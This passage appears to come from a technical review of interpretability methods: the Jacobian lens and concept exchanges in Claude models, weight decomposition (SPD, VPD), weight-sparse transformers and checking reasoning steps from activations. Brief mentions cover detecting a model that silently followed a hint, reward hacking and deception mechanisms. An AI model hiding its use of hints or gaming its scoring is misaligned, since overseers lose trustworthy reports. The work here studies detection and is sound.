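The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. A Jacobian computed on a single prompt also reflects how a concept is used in that prompt, and averaging is meant to remove this effect.

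Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They number its layers from 0 to 100, so that a layer's number is also its depth in percent. One of their questions has the answer "red", with Mars as the bridge entity:

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Top words, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Fragments below layer 58, then Mars, then red |
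| Tuned | Trained to match the model's final prediction | Red from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian | Average of the Jacobians | Color, then Mars, then red |

Of the three lenses, the tuned lens predicts the model's next word best and the J-lens worst. The J-lens's weaker prediction is an advantage for finding intermediate values, because a lens that predicts the answer well tends to skip the steps before it. On six kinds of task with known intermediate words, the J-lens ranked those words higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and larger on the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes, misspellings and questions in other languages. No lens gave useful readings in the first third of the model.

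Anthropic also published responses it had invited from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that a trained linear map learns which concepts usually follow from the present one, because later layers compute them. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation holds now.

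There is a complication, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive mathematically. If activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the later activations:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

where $f$ stands for everything that the later layers do. Take a single number $h$ and $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ follows a bell curve with variance 1, the average derivative is 3 and the best linear slope is also 3. If $h$ is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best slope is 1, because $h^3$ equals $h$ at both points. Nanda's contrast between derivatives and regression therefore depends on activations not following a bell curve. The two lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next word while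 the J-lens includes later ones. This may matter more. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens that leave out later words do only slightly better than the logit lens in the published tests.

Yan and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs contributes most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours and mostly reflect the next word. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects made intermediate concepts easier to read. An attempt to separate the next-word part from the concept part failed because weakening one also weakened the other. A high-ranking word may therefore be an intermediate value or just a word the model is about to write.

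### How the exchange works

Each token $w$ has its own direction $v_w$ in every layer, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and find how much of each the activation contains, as $c = V^{\dagger}h$. The symbol $V^\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which takes the overlap between the two directions into account. They then compute

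$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$.

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The activation's first two numbers equal 2 times the spider direction plus 0.5 times the ant direction, so $c = (2, 0.5)$. A plain dot product with the ant direction would have given 1.7, mostly because the two directions overlap. Exchanging the two coefficients leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", so the activation becomes (1.7, 1.6, 5).

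The third number has not changed, because the exchange doesn't affect anything at right angles to both directions. But a feature with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) overlaps with "ant", so its reading rises from 4.24 to 4.96. The exchange is therefore guaranteed to leave a feature's reading unchanged only if the feature doesn't overlap with either word.

Distributed alignment search learns its directions from the effects of swaps, so it can find a dormant pathway. The J-lens has less opportunity to do so because it fixes its directions before anyone chooses a question. The formula also offers some protection against inserting a value the model never computed, because if the activation contains neither word, both entries of $c$ are zero and the exchange does nothing.

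### Spiders, ants and arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they exchanged "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the true bridge entity with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Exchanges along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

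An intermediate value can also be an adjective or a planned rhyme, rather than an entity. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the J-lens showed the English word "big" as an intermediate step. Exchanging the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". In a rhyming couplet, exchanging the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme affected Sonnet 4.5's earlier word choice, an effect Hanna and Ameisen had found little sign of in Qwen-3.

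In a longer chain, Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, by way of 21 and 42. All three numbers rose in the J-lens ranking after the first third of the model. At the last token, 21 ranked first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by replacing activations. Nanda adds that directions computed by averaging activations, without the J-lens, worked in the same layers. Because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 of the model's layers, the boundaries between the stages may look sharper than they are.

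These steps run in order, unlike the reversed hops in Llama 3. The two results are compatible because a model can memorise a direct link between two entities but is unlikely to have memorised this sum.

### Is the answer hidden in the intermediate?

The spider exchange has a simpler possible explanation. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the direction for "6". Exchanging the animal directions would then change the answer directly, without any step from animal to number of legs.

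Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the bridge exchange worked only because it carried part of the answer. They exchanged either the bridge entities or the answers, starting at different depths. If the bridge exchange depended on the answer, both exchanges should take effect in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge exchange took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. The comparison covers only the trials in which the exchange succeeded, so it doesn't rule out that the bridge exchange carried part of the answer on other questions.

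Nanda raises a related possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might find a general "Frenchness" and a general "capital city" in parallel and add them to get Paris. France would then be readable without being an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because of the difference in depth. But in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two students found exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the bridge entity. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that have a simple linear relation. So for Qwen, the two-hop result doesn't yet show that the bridge entity is a separate step.

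### The part of a representation that matters

A model's representation of China contains much more than a tendency to say "China". Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which part of it the model uses in reasoning. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

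For each of 90 two-hop questions, they built a direction for the bridge entity without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same entity in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split this direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, and then exchanged each part separately:

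| What they exchanged | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. When the remainder changes from China to France, later layers can compute "France" from it and write the result into the J-space, which then affects the answer. Holding the J-space part fixed blocks this route.

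The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output, so a strong effect relative to their share of the variance is partly expected. The fall from 28% to 6% is more informative because it shows that everything outside the J-space affects these answers mainly through it. On ordinary runs, later layers may still use the rest of the representation to keep the J-space filled, and other questions about China may depend on it directly.

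### When the exchange fails

If later computation can read "France" wherever it needs a country, a single exchange should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. They then tested countries, months, animals and number words in 192 trials, with four questions for each category. The exchange succeeded in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

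The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the activation. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match words such as "three". The second explanation would fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B represents sums as positions on circles.

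The J-lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction in text that a model reads, shows up as two separate words that a reader has to connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives directions for longer expressions. In five models, exchanging these directions promoted the answer that matched the new concept in 27.6–60.9% of trials. Removing the old concept without adding the new one did so in only 4–5%, so the new answer doesn't come merely from suppressing the old one.

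In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) study models that process images as well as text, and they represent a concept by a set of related tokens instead of its name alone. Exchanging one concept for another redirected the models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning, and larger sets generally had larger effects. A larger set may capture more of the concept, but exchanging it also alters more of the activation, so it is less likely to isolate the concept cleanly.

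A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all rank highly, but the ranking doesn't show that eight is the number of legs or that the model derived it from the spider. For a question about two people from two countries, the J-lens might list both countries without showing which person is from which. The exchange can test such a link, but only for a pair of words that a researcher has already chosen.

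The top J-lens words can include some that the question doesn't need. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, its top J-lens words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Nanda describes a similar effect with the name "Michael Jordan", where a model recalls both basketball and Chicago before the question appears. A top J-lens word may therefore be an intermediate value, but its presence doesn't prove that it is.

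### Steps that leave no word behind

Some computations don't use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, including one in Spanish, and exchanged the name of each passage's language for another while the model read the question. When asked which language the Spanish passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all four tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model used it for a given task.

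In another test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters in the line. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers also appeared when the researchers asked which letter the number starts with, and the exchange changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number. The results were similar across eleven passages.

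Gurnee and colleagues call computations that bypass the J-space "automatic," but they have no rule for predicting which computations will do so. The model may therefore have performed a step even if a reading of the J-space doesn't show it.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-hop questions but barely changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. This suggests that a written step can replace one the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

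### Results in other models

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used a J-lens built from 25 prompts. It reproduced the results on other languages and misspellings, and partly reproduced the finding that a model can keep a concept active when told to. It did not reproduce the results on rhymes and arithmetic, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or the experiments contained mistakes. Nanda still finds the overall case for a shared store of intermediate values convincing, but much of the evidence for the details so far comes from Anthropic's own models.

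The exchange may also work only in a few layers. *MicroLens* (2026) tested the small model Gemma-3-4B-it on opposites, such as answering "due" when given "undue". Exchanging "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. In earlier layers, the J-lens read the activation as formatting symbols, and from layer 21 the necessary information had already passed to later tokens. The word "comfortable" had no usable layer, because the J-lens did not rank it in its top five until layer 23. These words were in the prompt. A bridge entity might be harder to exchange, since the model has to compute it first. An exchange in a small model may therefore fail because the lens finds the word too late, even if the model uses that word.

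Another test is to insert a concept and ask the model what it is thinking of. Sonnet 4.5 named the inserted concept in most trials. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated this test with other models, including Ouro-2.6B, which passes activations through the same layers several times. As the insertion got stronger, the concept rose in Ouro's ranking of possible answers until the model could report it. The concept also rose in Qwen3.6-27B's ranking, but its rank remained about a hundred times too low for the model to report it.

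Nanda expects the J-lens to give many false positives and would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. A reader tested this in a comment on Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the web version of the response. The reader used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript, a lead smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control examples without a hidden hint, the J-lens scored 0.591, which the reader took as a sign that it wasn't finding a pattern where none existed. This is one informal test of one behaviour, but it shows why a readout should have to beat a simple analysis of the text.

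### Models that describe activations

A ranked list of single words describes an activation only crudely, so activation verbalisers produce sentences instead. Patchscopes does this without training, by letting the model continue from a copied activation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which city it refers to. A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a written description in place of the sparse code.

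According to Gurnee and colleagues, these methods can express phrases and relations that the J-lens cannot, but they require far more resources and may produce content that isn't in the activation. They also gave several tools to an automated agent that investigates a model's behaviour. Nanda reports that the J-lens did somewhat better than SAEs and, in some settings, about as well as natural-language autoencoders, but much worse on unexpected changes of language and on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Nanda isn't sure the reference answers were right, because they relied on natural-language autoencoders.

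A verbaliser that is itself a language model could report an inference step that the model under study never took. The activation at "Tower" contains the identity of the Eiffel Tower, and the verbaliser could infer Paris from that. Training it to answer questions correctly might encourage this. The J-lens is less prone to this error because it is a fixed linear map, although an overlap between the directions for the tower and for Paris could still produce a false reading. A researcher who gets "Paris" from a verbaliser would still have to exchange it for Rome in the original model and see whether the river in the answer changes.

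## Is it easier to separate the weights than the activations?

A model's weights, the fixed numbers in its matrices, carry out the steps of a computation. An activation that represents Paris holds only the result of one such step. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for studying weights because reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them.

Transcoders describe computation, but they replace a layer with a substitute of a different design, which may compute the layer's output differently. Researchers could instead split the weights into parts that add up to the original matrices. Any selection of those parts is still a network of the original design, and researchers could permanently change a step by editing the part that performs it.

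### Splitting a matrix

Single weights are usually no easier to interpret than single neurons. Suppose a small matrix receives the direction (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Colosseum, and has to write (0.6, 0.8) for Paris and (0.8, −0.6) for Rome:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

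Each term on the right is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to another. The first term maps the direction for the Eiffel Tower to the direction for Paris. The second term contributes nothing on a text about the tower, so removing it there doesn't change the result.

The same matrix also splits into rank-one pieces in infinitely many other ways. For example, two pieces that read (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can add up to $W$, but the Eiffel Tower input then needs both. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. The split can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

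*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and trains them to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD. Every component takes as much memory as the whole model. Researchers have to guess how many components an input needs, and APD works only for a narrow range of guesses. Gradients are also often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

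Their replacement for APD, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits the weights into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. It trains a separate function to predict which subcomponents an input needs, and tests the predictions by weakening the others at random. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks they tried, including two on which APD struggled.

In language models, predictions of importance need to account for context, because the same word can matter in one place and not in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". SPD's original function would give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more at "manager".

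### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a whole language model. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.

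A second transformer reads the activations from every layer of the original model and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. A score of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. VPD tests these scores by multiplying each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

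If $g_c = 1$, the subcomponent keeps its full strength whatever the value of $r_c$. If $g_c = 0.2$ and $r_c = 0.5$, it keeps 60% of its strength. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

VPD draws some values of $r_c$ at random, as SPD does, and finds the others with an adversary that adjusts them step by step to damage the predictions as much as possible. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove it too.

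If this were the only training signal, the second transformer could mark everything as important, so VPD also penalizes the total importance. That penalty alone doesn't favor splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent is important on eight tokens, four for each job. If it is split in two, one half is still necessary on each of the eight tokens, so the total importance stays the same. VPD therefore adds another penalty, which is $n \log_2(1+n)$, leaving out constants, for a subcomponent that is important on $n$ tokens. This penalty is $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the original subcomponent and $2 \times 4 \log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the two halves together.

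### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together and check whether the output stays the same. Suppose subcomponent A raises the score for "the Seine" by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the test would accept both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 3, so the model was using A. VPD also tests partial and separate removals, so it has to mark both as important.

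VPD can miss redundant subcomponents. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. VPD also tries removing both, so it must mark at least one as important. But it need not mark the other, because keeping the first is enough to preserve the output. An unmarked subcomponent may therefore still belong to a backup route, such as a memorised link from the tower to the Seine alongside the route through Paris.

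Testing every combination also rules out a decomposition that only memorises. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each text in the training data, which gives the right output on that text and is marked as important only there. Removing all the other components would reproduce the output exactly. But if some of them stayed on, they would add their own outputs and ruin the prediction.

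### A four-layer language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the remainder $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

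| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 puts the model back where it was after about an eighth of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a large sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. VPD replaces every layer, but the models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

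With their usual training, transcoders on the same four-layer model raised the loss more than VPD did for a given number of active units. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the model's final output, as VPD does, some did better than VPD. The best of those trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each layer also received the errors of the layers below, these transcoders raised it by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had apparently fitted one test setting instead of what each layer computes.

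VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents, and the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders used more units whenever they had more available.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for VPD over the same increase in size. But VPD's low rate is partly a sign of instability, because its subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run. Between runs from different random starting points, the average best cosine similarity for the directions they write was 0.48. It was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their usual training, although transcoders trained on the final output scored no better than VPD.

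Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent that takes the model from the tower to Paris could be one of several valid descriptions of that step.

### How much damage an adversary can do

The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search for harmful removals, but a longer search finds combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal greatly changes the model's output. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

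Part of this may be unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 to the output, with a random sign. The noise typically sums to about 1 in size, which the model can tolerate. An adversary that deletes only the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which sum to about 50. This makes the output useless, even though the model wasn't using any of these circuits. Requiring robustness to every possible removal would therefore rule out a correct description of a model in superposition.

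To make such tuning harder, Bushnaq and colleagues had the adversary use the same removals on all 128 texts in a test batch. The divergences were still high, so noise specific to single texts probably doesn't explain all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust. They propose judging it by the removals that people would make in practice. For instance, someone who deletes subcomponents for biology needs the model to behave as before on other subjects, but doesn't need protection against a combination that only an optimiser would find. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness such edits require.

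### Attention across several heads

VPD also covers attention, which circuit tracing usually leaves unexplained, by splitting the matrices that produce queries and keys. Leaving out distance and a scaling factor, a head's attention score from token $t$ to an earlier token $s$ becomes

$$\sum_{c,k} (v_c \cdot h_t)\,(u_c \cdot u_k)\,(v_k \cdot h_s),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents, $k$ runs over key subcomponents, and $u_c$ and $u_k$ include only the part that belongs to this head. Each term depends on one property of the current word and one property of the earlier word. Because a subcomponent covers the whole matrix, the same pair can act in several heads at once.

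In the second layer, one such pair directs attention to the preceding few tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The behaviour is spread over most of the layer, although researchers often attribute it to a single "previous token head". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also finds weak signs that the heads read different information from those tokens, which would let the model carry more information forward than one head could.

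A more selective pair detects phrases such as "it is". Its query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and its key subcomponent to "it". The query subcomponent is also strongly active on the verb in "she is", but its causal importance there is usually low because there is no matching key. Activity alone would therefore be a misleading guide to when the model uses the query subcomponent. The pair also makes mistakes. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

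### Six parts or 150

The same model completes "The princess lost" with "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, and found that six were enough when they removed all the others. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two use "lost" to predict a pronoun.

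| | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Everything else weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversary chooses what else to remove | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they can't suppress other parts of the model that promote different words. They therefore look like a complete explanation only when the adversary doesn't choose what else to remove. A search that had to withstand the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and even these don't capture everything.

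Both sets also predict "her" more confidently than the model does. A search that chooses what to keep can favour the right answer by dropping whatever makes that answer less likely. This problem applies to circuits in general, because most methods test them by removing or averaging everything else at once. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons for verb agreement passed a test of this kind. Such circuits may be necessary and sufficient for a good score and still omit much of the model's computation.

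For "The prince lost", the search found a small circuit of six different subcomponents that predict "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model still predicted "his". The male pronoun therefore seems to be the default, which the model overrides when it detects a woman.

In another case, one step depends on the result of another. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer brings forward information about the opening bracket, which helps form a third-layer query for an opening symbol. Removing the third layer's attention output at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still gave some probability to a closing bracket, but mostly to the wrong kind. "A bracket is open" and "it is an angle bracket" are therefore partly separate intermediate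 values, although nobody has explained all 158 subcomponents of the full circuit.

### Editing a step by hand

If a subcomponent performs one step, changing the direction it writes should change that step everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". When they replaced its write direction with the one for the letter "o", the model began to predict surprised faces. The equivalent in the Eiffel Tower case would be to keep the part that recognises the tower and make it write "Rome".

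They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA produced the new emoticon with fewer side effects than the edit. Trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more on the rest of the data. The edit is evidence that this subcomponent does what its label suggests. But the researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the result doesn't show that most steps are as easy to change.

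### Steps that are always in use

VPD separates two mechanisms by finding texts that require one but not the other. This could make it less useful for checking reasoning, since a general mechanism for planning or deception might be active on nearly every token once a model has learned it.

VPD can find a mechanism that is used on nearly every token. It found both of the subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Separation is harder when several mechanisms in the same matrix are active nearly all the time, because no text can then be used to tell them apart. Mechanisms that each operate on half of all tokens should be separable in principle, but it isn't clear that the current training would separate them.

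The importance scores may also be unreliable, because another neural network produces them. That network is wider than the model it describes and receives the whole text as input, including later words, so it could select subcomponents that give the right answer for the wrong reason. The random and adversarial removals are the main protection against this, which makes the failures at 160 steps more serious.

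Another problem is that VPD's successful results come only from small models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD produces uninterpretable parts and poor edits in larger models, though the paper proposes a rival method and may therefore emphasize such failures. Even in small models, the graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

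### Training a model to be separable

All these methods are attempts to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to be less tangled in the first place. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

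The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The researchers could follow the type of mark as an intermediate value through every weight involved. But the circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so changing those parts could affect other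 behaviour.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Long nested lists should therefore fool it, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, less than a single bracket among ten. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the removal test alone, because it confirms a prediction about inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

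The model also tracks the type of a variable in two steps. When it reads "current = set()", it copies the name "current" to the token "set()". When the name appears later, another attention head attends to the token carrying that name and retrieves the type. The researchers chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, but each still took about a day to interpret. More complex tasks involved nodes with several roles.

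Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as an open problem.

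Later work has tested how much the sparsity helps. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines how conclusions about circuits change with the sparsity and the method of extraction. Its models have about 416 million parameters and are trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Between 0% and 90% of their weights are zero, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

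A sparse model doesn't directly explain an existing one, so Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those involving deception, so that it wouldn't have to reproduce everything a large model can do.

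## Can a step in a chain of reasoning be marked right or wrong from the inside?

Splitting a model's weights can reveal which part performs a step, but not whether the step is correct. Verifiers check written steps using only the text, which doesn't always match the computation behind it. Several groups have therefore tried to judge steps from the activations or attribution graphs of the model that wrote them. If errors produce a recognisable pattern in this internal data, a researcher could detect a wrong step without already knowing what the correct step is.

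### One graph for each written step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues took this approach in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. For each step the model wrote, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token and pruned it in the usual way.

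These graphs differ in size and contain different units, so CRV reduces each one to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the output, such as the probability of the most likely next token. Others describe the units, such as their average and highest activation, and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes connect and how short the path is from the prompt to the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees then learns which combinations of numbers accompany mistakes.

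To train it, the researchers needed thousands of labelled steps. They had Llama evaluate arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions with up to ten operators, and solve word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. For the expressions, a larger Llama model judged each step, and a program checked whether the partly simplified expression still had the right value. The researchers kept only steps where the two agreed. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. On a sample of 100 expressions, the larger model agreed with human annotators on 84.1% of steps, and the annotators agreed with one another on 87.3%.

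Most of these disagreements were about steps that came after a mistake. Such a step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so the researchers discarded every step after the first error in each chain.

They report two main measures. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The false-positive rate is the share of right steps that the classifier flags as wrong, here with the threshold set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

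| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| AUROC, best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
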